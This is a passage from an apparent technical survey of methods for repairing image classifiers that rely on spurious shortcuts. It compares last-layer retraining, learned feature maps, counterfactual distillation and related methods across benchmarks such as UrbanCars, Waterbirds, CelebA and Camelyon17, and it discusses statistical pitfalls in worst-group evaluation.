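Every text-guided method made logistic regression perform worse than on the original features. Average accuracy also fell, so the methods did not simply trade average accuracy for robustness. Knowing the true shortcuts helped PRISM and PRISM-mini but still left them well below 38.7%. When images were classified by comparing their features with text vectors instead, FairerCLIP did much better. So did SEM, a newer method that changes only the text vectors, which reached 61.3%.

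The reported accuracies of individual runs are all multiples of 1/62, so the worst group seems to have 62 test images. Each image then accounts for 1.6 points, and PRISM-mini's lead over PRISM with the true shortcuts is a difference of two images. The gap between 38.7% and 81.2% is far too large to be explained by such noise.

Mertia and colleagues offer two explanations for why naming the shortcuts correctly isn't enough. The first is that the text directions for the two shortcuts overlap (cosine similarity 0.58), so removing one leaves much of the other. This can't explain the PRISM-mini result, because that method removes every named direction and all their combinations. The second explanation, that the projections also remove information about the class, fits better with the loss of average accuracy.

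The class names probably made this problem worse. "Urban" and "country" describe a setting, but the core feature is the type of vehicle. In the test with true shortcuts, the descriptions specified the background and the object but let the vehicle type vary, and one described an urban car as an SUV. PRISM therefore received accurate information about the shortcuts but almost none about vehicle type, the feature it should keep. A test with class names such as "sedan" and "truck" would be fairer to the text-guided methods.

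### Learning a map from confusable pairs

The map is learned without text, starting from pairs of training images that belong to different classes but have very similar frozen features. If the background strongly affects the features, such pairs should often share a background.

For random pairs from different classes, the frequencies follow from the dataset's design. An urban and a country car have the same type of background with probability $2\cdot0.95\cdot0.05=9.5\%$, and likewise the same type of object. They share at least one with probability $1-0.905^2=18.1\%$. Mertia and colleagues compared this with the pairs whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold:

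| The two images share | All pairs from different classes | Very similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| background and object | 0.9% | 47.6% |
| only the background | 8.6% | 35.2% |
| only the object | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| neither | 81.9% | 5.2% |

The right-hand column covers only 986 of 16 million pairs. Of those 986, 94.8% share at least one shortcut and almost half share both, although the method is given no information about backgrounds or objects.

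Average similarities help explain this. Pairs of images with the same class and background had a mean cosine similarity of 0.630. The mean was 0.589 for pairs that differed only in background and 0.584 for pairs that differed only in class, so changing the background affects the backbone's features almost as much as changing the class of car.

The method has four steps:

1. Collect the set $\mathcal{P}$ of pairs from different classes whose similarity is above a threshold $\tau_{\text{push}}$.
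2. Collect a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of about equal size, made up of pairs from the same class whose similarity is below a threshold $\tau_{\text{pull}}$.
3. Learn a square matrix $W$, starting from the identity, that pushes the pairs in $\mathcal{P}$ apart and pulls the pairs in $\mathcal{Q}$ together.
4. Fit logistic regression with balanced classes on the transformed features.

Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between $Wx_i$ and $Wx_j$, where $x_i$ is the frozen feature vector of image $i$, and let $[a]_+$ be $a$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Step 3 minimises the sum of the two losses

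$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{push}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}}[s_{ij}-m_{\text{push}}]_+,\qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pull}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{Q}}[m_{\text{pull}}-s_{ij}]_+ .$$

The thresholds determine which pairs the map should move, and the margins $m_{\text{push}}$ and $m_{\text{pull}}$ determine how far. Once a pair reaches its margin, it no longer affects the map.

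An example with a bird feature of $\pm1$ and a background feature of $\pm2$ shows what the losses do. A waterbird $(1,2)$ and a landbird $(-1,2)$ on the same background have a cosine similarity of 0.6, while two waterbirds on different backgrounds, $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$, have a similarity of $-0.6$. Doubling the bird feature and halving the background feature swaps these values, so the two waterbirds become more similar than the waterbird and the landbird.

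The map has also changed which feature penalised logistic regression can use with a smaller penalty. The background had the larger variance before, and now the bird does. Whitening would only have made the two variances roughly equal. The learned map can go further because the class labels determine which directions it stretches and which it shrinks.

On UrbanCars, this raised worst-group accuracy from 38.7% to 81.2%, averaged over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Average accuracy also rose to 90.6%, from a baseline reported as 81.2% in the main results and 83.9% in the supplement. Training images with misleading shortcuts lay on average 47% of the way towards the opposite class in the original features, and 11% of the way after the map.

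The gain depends on the backbone. In single runs, the map raised worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 87.1% with SigLIP, another image-text model, but only from 80.6% to 83.9% with DINOv3, which learned from images without labels. Plain logistic regression on DINOv3 features came within a percentage point of the learned map on CLIP features. If the backbone can be chosen freely, switching to a better one may help as much as using the map.

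### Single shortcuts and ablations

Mertia and colleagues also tested three datasets that each contain one shortcut. In BAR, the task is to recognise an action and the shortcut is the place where it usually happens. In BFFHQ, the task is to classify a face by age and the shortcut is another demographic attribute. The table gives worst-group accuracy with logistic regression on CLIP features.

| Dataset | Training images that contradict the shortcut | Original features | PRISM | Learned map |
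|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| BAR | 1% | 70.4% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| BAR | 5% | 78.9% | 83.1% | 84.5% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 78.0% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| BFFHQ | 1% | 82.8% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| BFFHQ | 2% | 87.6% | 89.6% | 90.7% |
| BFFHQ | 5% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 95.9% |

The learned map had the highest worst-group accuracy in every row, but its advantage was much smaller than on UrbanCars. PRISM improved on the original features in BAR and BFFHQ, where the language model had to name only one familiar kind of shortcut. The map's lead over PRISM on BAR was only 1.4 points, no more than the map's standard deviation at the lower ratio.

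On BFFHQ, the map's lead over PRISM grew from 0.8 to 3.1 points as the shortcut pointed to the wrong class in more images. This makes sense, because two images from different classes can share a shortcut only if it points to the wrong class for one of them. Without such images, $\mathcal{P}$ would contain no pairs of the intended kind.

Both losses are necessary. In single runs on UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy was as follows:

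| Losses | Without margins | With margins |
|---|---|---|
| Push only | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| Pull only | 61.3% | 6.5% |
| Both | 79.0% | 83.9% |

When both losses were present, the margins added 4.8 points, or three test images. Using only the pull loss, with a margin, gave 6.5%, far below the 38.7% for the original features. Pulling distant images of a class together can also bring the two classes closer to each other, and nothing prevents this without the push loss. It is unclear why pulling without a margin worked so much better.

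Wrong labels will probably cause problems for this method. A landbird mislabelled "waterbird" will look very similar to many correctly labelled landbirds, so these pairs will enter $\mathcal{P}$ even though their similarity doesn't come from a shortcut. The map would then be fitted to separate images of the same kind of bird. A higher threshold wouldn't necessarily help, since mislabelled images can produce some of the most similar pairs.

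### Choosing the thresholds

Raising $\tau_{\text{push}}$ excludes more of the ordinary pairs that share no shortcut, but raising it too far leaves too few pairs to learn from. On UrbanCars, the proportion of pairs with a common background or object rose steadily with the threshold, with no natural cut-off. Mertia and colleagues chose the thresholds and margins separately for each dataset on validation data. They report that results stayed within a few points of the best across a broad range of thresholds around the chosen ones, and varied most where few pairs remained.

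The method needs no group labels, but tuning it on the UrbanCars validation set uses information about the groups indirectly. Li and colleagues built this set so that each shortcut matches the class in only half of the images. Both shortcuts are therefore wrong in a quarter of the validation images, compared with 0.25% of the training images. Even choosing the thresholds by average validation accuracy will favour settings that work when both shortcuts are wrong.

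Holstege and colleagues set themselves a harder task by using a skewed Waterbirds validation set. Only 13 of its waterbirds, about 5%, were on land, so these had little influence on the choice of penalty.

Applying the same standard to UrbanCars would require a validation set with the training proportions. Among 1,000 such images, both shortcuts would be misleading in only two or three. A threshold that corrected the errors on those images could easily score lower than one that classified a few more ordinary images correctly. The results vary little with the choice of threshold, which suggests that the map might still work, but a test with a skewed validation set would show more directly whether it does.

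## Repair when minority examples are very few

In practice, a validation set may contain only two or three images that reveal the shortcut, especially in medicine, where labelled images are scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026) designed the experiments in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* around this problem. (Classifiers that use shortcuts are called Clever Hans classifiers, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but responded to other cues.) Delzer and Bender applied five repair methods to the same trained networks, using the same small datasets.

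### Eight training images per minority group

The study used five kinds of images:

| Dataset | Class to predict | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | small square is dark or bright | brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | person smiles or not | opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | hair is blond or not | gender |
| Camelyon17 | tissue contains breast cancer metastases or not | colour cast of the hospital's images |
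| Follicles | follicle in a rat ovary is primordial or growing | size of the follicle |

For each of the first four, Delzer and Bender drew 800 training and 200 validation images in two versions. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matches the class in 98% of images, leaving two minority groups with 1% of the images each. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two values of the spurious feature and the other is split 98 to 2, leaving one minority group. In both versions, each minority group has 8 training and 2 validation images. Follicles has 1,507 images, too few to resample, so they used it unchanged. Its smallest group has 93 training images.

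The backbone was a ResNet-18 that outputs 512 features and was trained from random weights. Before any repair, its worst-group accuracy was below 10% on four of the nine datasets.

### The five repairs

Delzer and Bender reused training images for deep feature reweighting (DFR), because holding some out would have weakened the network for every other method too. The balanced subset therefore had 32 images, or 372 for Follicles. They continued training the last layer on this subset without a penalty, whereas the original DFR uses held-out data, an L1 penalty and an average over ten subsets. Their version is weaker, and they note that reusing training images probably made it less effective.

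Group DRO updated the whole network, starting from the trained one.

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both estimate the direction of the spurious feature at some layer of the network. In the variant that usually worked best, this direction is the difference between the mean features of images with and without the spurious feature, within one class. P-ClArC projects this direction out, much as RoboShot does, but sets each image's component along it to the average for images without the spurious feature instead of to zero. It then retrains the layers that follow the projection. RR-ClArC leaves the features in place and penalizes how strongly the output changes along the direction.

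Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates new minority examples:

1. A generative model edits an image until the network changes its prediction.
2. A teacher judges whether the class has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, the edit probably altered the spurious feature, so the edited image joins the training set with its original label.
4. The last layer is trained further on the enlarged set.

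The teacher is meant to be a human expert. In these experiments it was a second network, trained on data without the spurious correlation.

### Results with true group labels

Each cell gives worst-group accuracy and then the average over the four groups, with every group counting equally.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 / 51.1 | 4.8 / 52.1 | 50.3 / 61.3 | 37.3 / 78.6 | 53.6 / 79.6 | 88.3 / 94.5 |
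| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 / 68.1 | 50.0 / 73.9 | 58.8 / 77.1 | 63.0 / 85.2 | 81.0 / 92.4 | 78.0 / 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 / 51.3 | 34.1 / 57.5 | 4.8 / 56.3 | 27.6 / 65.9 | 32.6 / 68.7 | 51.2 / 79.6 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 / 59.4 | 1.5 / 58.2 | 42.7 / 64.0 | 14.3 / 65.6 | 65.4 / 80.5 | 84.4 / 86.6 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 / 72.7 | 35.8 / 73.1 | 39.4 / 73.0 | 38.8 / 74.4 | 55.8 / 74.5 | 52.1 / 79.1 |
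| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 / 76.2 | 41.8 / 76.9 | 43.0 / 77.2 | 55.8 / 77.1 | 66.1 / 78.6 | 67.9 / 87.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 63.2 | 53.9 / 72.6 | 62.6 / 72.1 | 68.7 / 81.3 | 45.9 / 78.7 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 / 75.4 | 60.5 / 81.8 | 75.6 / 81.0 | 65.3 / 81.5 | 54.9 / 75.1 | 36.2 / 75.4 |
| Follicles | 48.1 / 72.5 | 70.8 / 82.7 | 66.7 / 79.2 | 66.7 / 76.6 | 66.7 / 79.8 | 66.7 / 83.9 |
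| Mean of the nine | 22.3 / 64.7 | 35.8 / 68.8 | 48.4 / 71.3 | 47.9 / 75.2 | 60.5 / 78.9 | 63.4 / 84.1 |

DFR had the smallest average gain. It hardly changed worst-group accuracy on symmetric Squares, asymmetric Smiling or either version of Blond. The drop on symmetric Blond amounts to only four of the 165 images in the rarest test group. DFR did best on Follicles, where its balanced subset was more than ten times as large. But its lead in worst-group accuracy there, 70.8% to 66.7%, is probably a single image, because the reported accuracies match groups of 24 and 27 test images.

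CFKD was the most consistent method, with the highest group average on six datasets and the second highest on two. On asymmetric Camelyon17 it lowered worst-group accuracy by six points, and Delzer and Bender could not find the cause by inspecting the edited images.

The researchers who ran this comparison also developed CFKD, so the comparison is independent only for the other four methods. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender and other colleagues, 2023) proposed CFKD, and *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) presented the version used here.

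The teacher gave CFKD another advantage, since it had learned the core feature from balanced data that no other method could use, but CFKD received no group labels. CFKD depends on the teacher's judgement. When Bender and colleagues replaced it with random answers on Squares, the network's performance fell to chance level.

The 2025 paper reports the same group averages as the 2026 study for CFKD and group DRO on the symmetric datasets and Follicles, but mostly different ones for DFR. DFR's average on Camelyon17 was 71.9% in the 2025 paper and 63.2% in the 2026 study, while on Follicles it was 73.3% and 82.7%, respectively. These differences, whether due to the procedure or chance, are larger than many of the gaps between methods in the table.

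### Why 32 images achieved so little

Hill and colleagues found that a new last layer helps only if it is trained on better balanced data than the backbone was. The size of the smallest group limits how much balanced data there can be. With four groups and 8 images in the smallest, a balanced set can contain at most 32 of the 800 training images. The last layer has 1,026 parameters (512 weights and an intercept for each of the two classes). With so many more parameters than images, a perfect fit is weak evidence of which features matter.

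Suppose that 512 features were pure noise, each matching the class half of the time. With 32 images, three or four of these features would match the class, or its opposite, on at least 24 by chance. A core feature that is right 75% of the time would look no better. With the 372 images of the Follicles subset, chance would almost never produce a 75% match.

Eight images also represent a group poorly. The mean of a feature over 8 images has a standard error of 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for 93 images. Blond men vary in appearance, so the last layer may fit features particular to these eight men.

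Reusing training images adds another problem, which Delzer and Bender consider important. On most datasets, the network already classified all 32 images correctly. In logistic regression, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to $1-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. An image with $\hat p=0.999$ has 1/500 of the influence of one with $\hat p=0.5$, so training on images the network already classifies confidently barely changes the last layer. On Follicles, the network classified only 81.6% of the subset correctly, so there was more to correct.

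Symmetric Smiling also fits this explanation, although Delzer and Bender name Follicles as the only exception. The network classified only one of the eight training images in its worst group correctly, and DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 34.1%. But DFR also raised worst-group accuracy on asymmetric Squares, from 12.0% to 50.0%, even though the network had already fitted every training image.

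Delzer and Bender also suggest that the last layer may be the wrong place to correct simple features such as brightness, which earlier layers may separate more cleanly. The CFKD result is evidence against this. By their description, CFKD also changed only the last layer of the same network, yet it reached 88.3% on symmetric Squares, compared with 4.8% for DFR. If so, the frozen features contained the brightness of the square, and what DFR lacked was minority examples. (The 2025 paper says only that CFKD retrains "the classifier", which leaves open how many layers that includes.)

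A backbone trained on more data narrows the gap between DFR and CFKD. Bender and colleagues fitted linear classifiers on the features of UNI, a large pathology model, using 1,000 Camelyon17 images. The group average was 70.6% without a repair, 73.6% with DFR and 75.2% with CFKD. CFKD's lead over DFR was therefore 1.6 points, compared with 6.8 points with the small ResNet-18 in the same paper.

One could also keep all minority images out of the backbone's training data and use them only to refit the last layer. This worked well for Kirichenko and colleagues on much larger datasets. In Delzer and Bender's setting, it would give at most 10 unseen images per group, with none left for validation. This would avoid refitting the last layer on images the network has already fitted, but there would still be too few examples.

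### Group labels from explanation maps

Every method except CFKD needs group labels. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiments with labels from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by how the network reached its decision:

1. For each image $i$, compute a heatmap $h_i$ that divides the network's score among the parts of the image, or among the units of an inner layer.
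2. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, with weight $s_{ij}=e^{-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$. All other weights are zero.
3. Put the weights in a matrix $S$ and their row sums in a diagonal matrix $D$. Compute the eigenvectors of $I-D^{-1}S$ with the smallest eigenvalues, and use their entries as coordinates for the images. Images that are closely linked get similar coordinates.
4. Cluster the images by these coordinates, then look at each cluster to decide whether it reflects the shortcut.

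K-means and two other automatic clustering algorithms gave labels too poor to use, and DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, succeeded only occasionally. Delzer and Bender suspect that the cause was the extreme differences in group size, which also explain why k-means with two clusters failed in the earlier worked example. After trying many settings, they drew cluster boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. They doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have found the same clusters.

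Even so, they got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. SpRAy sometimes picked up patterns other than the shortcuts under study. In Camelyon17 it grouped images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and in Blond it often grouped them by background colour. These patterns may be real shortcuts in such small samples.

The table shows how many of the images SpRAy assigned to a minority group belonged there, and the effect on DFR (worst-group accuracy, then group average).

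| Dataset | Correct minority labels | DFR, true labels | DFR, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100% and 82% | 4.8 / 52.1 | 5.0 / 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 100% | 50.0 / 73.9 | 45.2 / 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 20% and 58% | 34.1 / 57.5 | 18.8 / 54.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 82% | 60.5 / 81.8 | 57.5 / 77.5 |
| Follicles | 76% and 63% | 70.8 / 82.7 | 66.7 / 76.1 |

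For Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 non-smiling images to the minority group, but only 6 belonged there. Because of these errors, drawing equally from the two inferred groups gives a sample in which about 10% of the non-smiling images contradict the shortcut, instead of the 50% that correct assignments would give. This is still five times the original share.

Label errors can't explain all the changes between the two sets of experiments. With SpRAy labels, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy on symmetric Squares rose from 53.6% to 75.2%, although the labels were almost identical to the true ones. Group DRO's rose from 4.8% to 40.8% on symmetric Smiling, where the SpRAy labels were much less accurate. Delzer and Bender attribute such changes mainly to choosing models using two validation images per minority group.

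### Choosing settings on a handful of images

An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 12.6 percentage points with 10 images and 4.0 with 100. With two images, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Suppose we compare two values of a penalty, or of $k$ for clusters or neighbours. One gives a true accuracy of 80% on the worst group and the other 70%. Treating their errors as independent and breaking ties at random, we would choose the better value this often:

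| Validation images in the group | Standard error at 80% | Better value chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.3 points | 58% |
| 10 | 12.6 points | 69% |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 95% |

Trying more settings makes the best score more misleading. If 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 70%, the best of them will score at least 90% on 10 images in 96% of cases. On 100 images, the best would typically score about 79%. Real settings tend to fail on the same images, which makes the effect somewhat weaker, but a wide search can still favour a setting that just happens to suit the few minority images available.

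Validation accuracy can be misleading when a minority group has only a few images. On symmetric Camelyon17, the uncorrected network classified both validation images from one minority group correctly and both from the other incorrectly. Its average accuracy across groups was 75.0% on the validation set but 55.3% on the test set.

Delzer and Bender found that such errors led them to choose poor settings. For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, validation accuracy was highest with the projection at the first layer, while test accuracy was highest with it at the sixth. For RR-ClArC on symmetric Smiling with SpRAy labels, the model with the best validation score had a group average of 57.0% on the test set. Another of the 20 top-scoring models would have come close to the best result with true labels. For DFR, they used the validation set only to decide when to stop training, so the problem affected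 it less.

More data would solve the problem, but collecting it can be expensive. If a group makes up 1% of the population, finding 100 examples by random sampling takes about 10,000 images, and someone must check each one for the spurious feature. When that isn't possible, it is safer to fix most settings in advance and compare only a few.

### More groups lower the worst accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is a minimum, so it tends to fall as the number of groups grows, even if no group is really harder than the others. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, analyse this effect. They treat the accuracies of $G$ groups as independent draws from one distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and give the expected minimum as

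$$\mu-\sigma\sqrt{2\ln G}.$$

For normally distributed accuracies, this formula holds only in the limit of many groups and overstates the drop when there are few. With four groups, it puts the minimum 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, but the exact value is 1.03.

Sampling error alone can produce a large drop. If the true accuracy is 80% in every group, the expected worst-group accuracy is:

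| Groups | 10 test images per group | 100 test images per group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 76% |
| 16 | 56% | 73% |
| 64 | 47% | 70% |

A score based on 16 groups is not comparable with one based on four. Dividing a fixed dataset into more groups also leaves fewer images in each, so the estimates become noisier and the smallest group limits the size of a balanced subset even more.

Mussard and colleagues tested this on photographs redrawn in different artistic styles. They used as many styles as classes, and each class appeared mostly in one style. On two of the smaller datasets, worst-group accuracy approached zero as the number of groups rose, while average accuracy stayed fairly high. On bird images, however, worst-group accuracy rose from about 84% with 4 groups to about 94% with 16, then fell to about 84% with 64. Adding classes and styles also changes the task and the training data,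 which the formula doesn't account for.

They also compared three ways to choose settings for networks trained on group-balanced subsamples. With 64 groups, on four of six datasets, choosing by worst-group validation accuracy gave lower worst-group test accuracy than choosing by average accuracy. Choosing by the average accuracy of the three worst groups was best on five of the six. On those five, it beat choosing by worst-group accuracy by ten points on the bird images, seven on plant images, and between one and four on the other three. With 16 groups, it was best on only two datasets.

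Mussard and colleagues trained whole networks and left last-layer retraining for future work, but the noise in a minimum over many small groups doesn't depend on which layers are trained. Averaging over the three worst groups offers little help on the usual benchmarks, however, because they have only four groups. The average leaves out only the best group, so it is close to the average over all groups.

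## Repair when the frozen features lack or mix the needed information

Last-layer retraining relies on the core feature, which may be missing from the frozen features or mixed with the spurious feature. If the two are mixed, the new classifier has to separate them.

Let $c$ be the bird and $s$ the background, each $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose the backbone mixes them by outputting the two numbers $c+s$ and $c-s$. Both numbers depend on the background, so dropping either one doesn't remove it. But together they still contain the information needed, because their sum is $2c$, and logistic regression on balanced data will recover $c$ by giving both numbers the same weight.

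Now suppose the backbone outputs only $c+s$. The output is zero whenever bird and background conflict, whichever bird the image shows, so the information about the bird is missing for exactly the minority groups.

In an intermediate case, the backbone outputs only $c+2s$, so the four groups have the values $-3$ (landbird on land), $-1$ (waterbird on land), $1$ (landbird on water) and $3$ (waterbird on water). The classes alternate, so any single threshold misclassifies at least one group and logistic regression fails. A nearest-neighbour vote would classify all four groups correctly.

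### Noise in the core feature

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, argue that a backbone trained on skewed data learns the core feature well only if that feature is less noisy than the spurious one. A feature is noisier the more often the training labels disagree with it. Labels can disagree with the core feature because annotators made mistakes, for example, and they disagree with the spurious feature in the 5% of Waterbirds images with the "wrong" background.

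They analyse a two-layer linear network with squared loss and unlimited data. In simplified form, let $u$ be the core signal and $v$ the spurious feature, with

$$y=u+\varepsilon_c,\qquad v=y+\varepsilon_s\ \text{ in training},\qquad v=\varepsilon_s\ \text{ afterwards}.$$

The noise terms $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_s$ are independent and have variances $\eta_c^2$ and $\eta_s^2$. If the network predicts $\alpha u+(1-\alpha)v$, its training error is $\alpha\varepsilon_c-(1-\alpha)\varepsilon_s$. The variance of this error is smallest at

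$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2}.$$

The network therefore uses both features, and the noisier one gets less weight.

If, for example, the backbone has room for only one feature, $\alpha u+(1-\alpha)v$, a new last layer can only rescale it. Dividing by $\alpha$ restores the full weight of the core signal but gives $v$ a weight of $(1-\alpha)/\alpha=\eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$. Because $v$ is now pure noise, this adds $\eta_c^4/\eta_s^2$ to the unavoidable error of $\eta_c^2$.

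| Core noise $\eta_c^2$ | Spurious noise $\eta_s^2$ | $\alpha$ | Weight of $v$ after rescaling | Error compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.25 times |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4 | 5 times |

Rescaling by less than $1/\alpha$ adds less noise but leaves the core signal too weak. If $u$ has variance 1, the best compromise in the second row still has 3.2 times the minimum error.

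For networks with more features, Ye and colleagues proved bounds that depend on the same ratio. If the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after retraining approaches a limit of at most $1+\eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$ times the minimum. If the core noise is larger, they proved a lower bound that also grows with this ratio, though a factor that depends on the learned weights can weaken it.

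In the earlier two-feature example, the bird feature was noisier than the background (90% against 95% agreement), yet balanced data repaired the classifier completely. That example assumed that the backbone outputs the two features as separate numbers. Ye and colleagues analyze whether training produces this separation.

They tested this by flipping labels in the training and held-out sets while keeping the test labels clean. They started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and compared the accuracy of a new last layer before and after training the backbone on the skewed data. On Waterbirds, training the backbone raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points without label noise but lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% noise. Training the backbone was already harmful at 6% label noise, just above the 5% noise in the background. On a version of CelebA with 6% spurious noise, the gain shrank from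 2.5 to 0.5 points. On images that combine a car or truck with a handwritten digit, the effect ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12 points.

These worst-group accuracies are higher than usual because Ye and colleagues defined groups only by the spurious feature. With noisy labels, grouping images by class as well would put many in the wrong group.

### Keeping some pretrained features

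Ye and colleagues' remedy, Freeze then Train, protects part of the pretrained representation from the labels:

1. Run the training images through the pretrained backbone and keep the principal components of its features, which are the directions with the highest variance. These make up a fraction $p$ of the final features and stay fixed.
2. Train a second copy of the backbone on the skewed data to supply the remaining features.
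3. Refit the last layer on all the features together, using balanced held-out data.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. With $p=0$, the method is standard training followed by last-layer retraining, and with $p=1$, it uses only pretrained features.

| Label noise | $p=0$ | $p=0.25$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 93.2% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
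| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% | 93.1% |

On Waterbirds with 10% noise, not training the backbone works as well as the best mixture. This depends on Waterbirds being easy for a pretrained network, which Izmailov and colleagues had also noticed. The frozen part can't supply a core feature that pretraining hasn't produced. On CelebA, also at 10% noise, the method with $p=0.25$ beat standard training by only 0.7 points.

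Label noise hurt methods that concentrate on misclassified examples during training more. CVaR-DRO, one such method, scored 77.8% on Waterbirds both on average and on the worst group at every noise level from 6% upwards. Landbirds make up 77.8% of the test set, so the classifier probably classified every image as a landbird.

The strength of the spurious feature also affects what a backbone learns first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves for a simplified network that early training favours the spurious feature if

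$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c,$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the two features and $\alpha$ now stands for how often the spurious feature agrees with the class. At 95% agreement, a spurious feature that is 12% stronger than the core feature is enough. This result is about the early stages of training, and the core feature may still catch up later.

### Looking for the core feature in earlier layers

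A network may compute a core feature in its middle layers and discard it before the last one. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore extended deep feature reweighting (DFR) to features from all layers:

1. Train the network in the standard way and freeze it.
2. Join the features from all its layers into one long vector and fit a linear classifier on group-balanced data. The penalty pushes all the weights attached to an unhelpful feature to zero together.
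3. Keep the features with the largest weights.
4. Fit a new linear classifier on these features, again with balanced data.

The table gives worst-group accuracy and its standard deviation over five runs with a ResNet-50. HAM10000 is a set of photographs of skin lesions.

| Dataset | DFR | Features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0 ± 0.7% | 88.6 ± 0.5% |
| HAM10000 | 67.3 ± 2.6% | 69.7 ± 1.8% |
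| Waterbirds | 92.8 ± 0.4% | 90.9 ± 0.5% |

These results are weak evidence that the last layer had lost anything important. The gain on HAM10000 is no larger than the variation between runs. The gain on CelebA is clearer, but the method only matches the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues got from the last layer alone. On Waterbirds, the extra features made performance worse, possibly because they gave the classifier more ways to fit a small balanced set.

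Most of the selected features came from late layers. When Hameed and colleagues selected features using unbalanced data, more came from early layers. They attribute this to strong spurious features in the early layers, so searching all layers without group labels could make the classifier rely more on those features.

### Features that respond to both lesion and patch

A year before introducing PRUSC, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert examined what individual features respond to before and after DFR, using Waterbirds and the skin-lesion dataset ISIC (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023). In ISIC, real coloured patches appear only next to benign lesions, and the patches next to malignant lesions were pasted into the images.

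| ISIC group | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report a 21-point gain for malignant lesions without a patch, the worst group before retraining. After retraining, the worst group is benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose by only 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%.

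After retraining, the model classifies images with a patch more accurately than images without one, in both classes. A classifier that ignored patches should do about equally well on both kinds of image. One possible explanation is that the new last layer can distinguish pasted patches from real ones, because every pasted patch in the retraining data appears with a malignant lesion.

The new last layer gave zero weight to 96% of the 2,048 features on ISIC and 65% on Waterbirds, leaving about 80 and 720 in use. Some of the dropped features may not have been spurious, because the L1 penalty used in DFR tends to keep only one of several features that carry the same information, and the balanced ISIC set had at most 240 images.

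Le and colleagues then mapped the image regions that activate individual features. Some features responded only to patches or image borders, and retraining had given these zero weight. Others responded only to the lesion. A third kind responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images with one, and the retrained last layer still used some of these. After retraining, maps for the whole classifier usually highlighted the lesion more than before, though in some images they still partly highlighted the patch.

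Mixed features don't prove that the predictions depend on the patch. In the opening example, $c+s$ and $c-s$ both respond to the background, but the background cancels when a classifier adds them. Le and colleagues looked at a small number of images and warn that activation maps may be inaccurate and that the results may not carry over to other datasets.

### How averaging over an image mixes its features

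Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured this dependence directly. Their images consist of an object, which determines the class, joined to a handwritten digit, which is the spurious feature. They replaced the object with one from another image and measured how much the network's output $f$ changed, then did the same for the digit. With $E_{\text{core}}$ and $E_{\text{spu}}$ for the two changes, the core share is the average over images of

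$$\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}}+E_{\text{spu}}} .$$

For a ResNet-18 with standard training, the core share of the prediction was 69.9%, and DFR raised it to 81.6%. The share was 95.6% for a network trained on data without the correlation, so retraining the last layer closed less than half of the gap.

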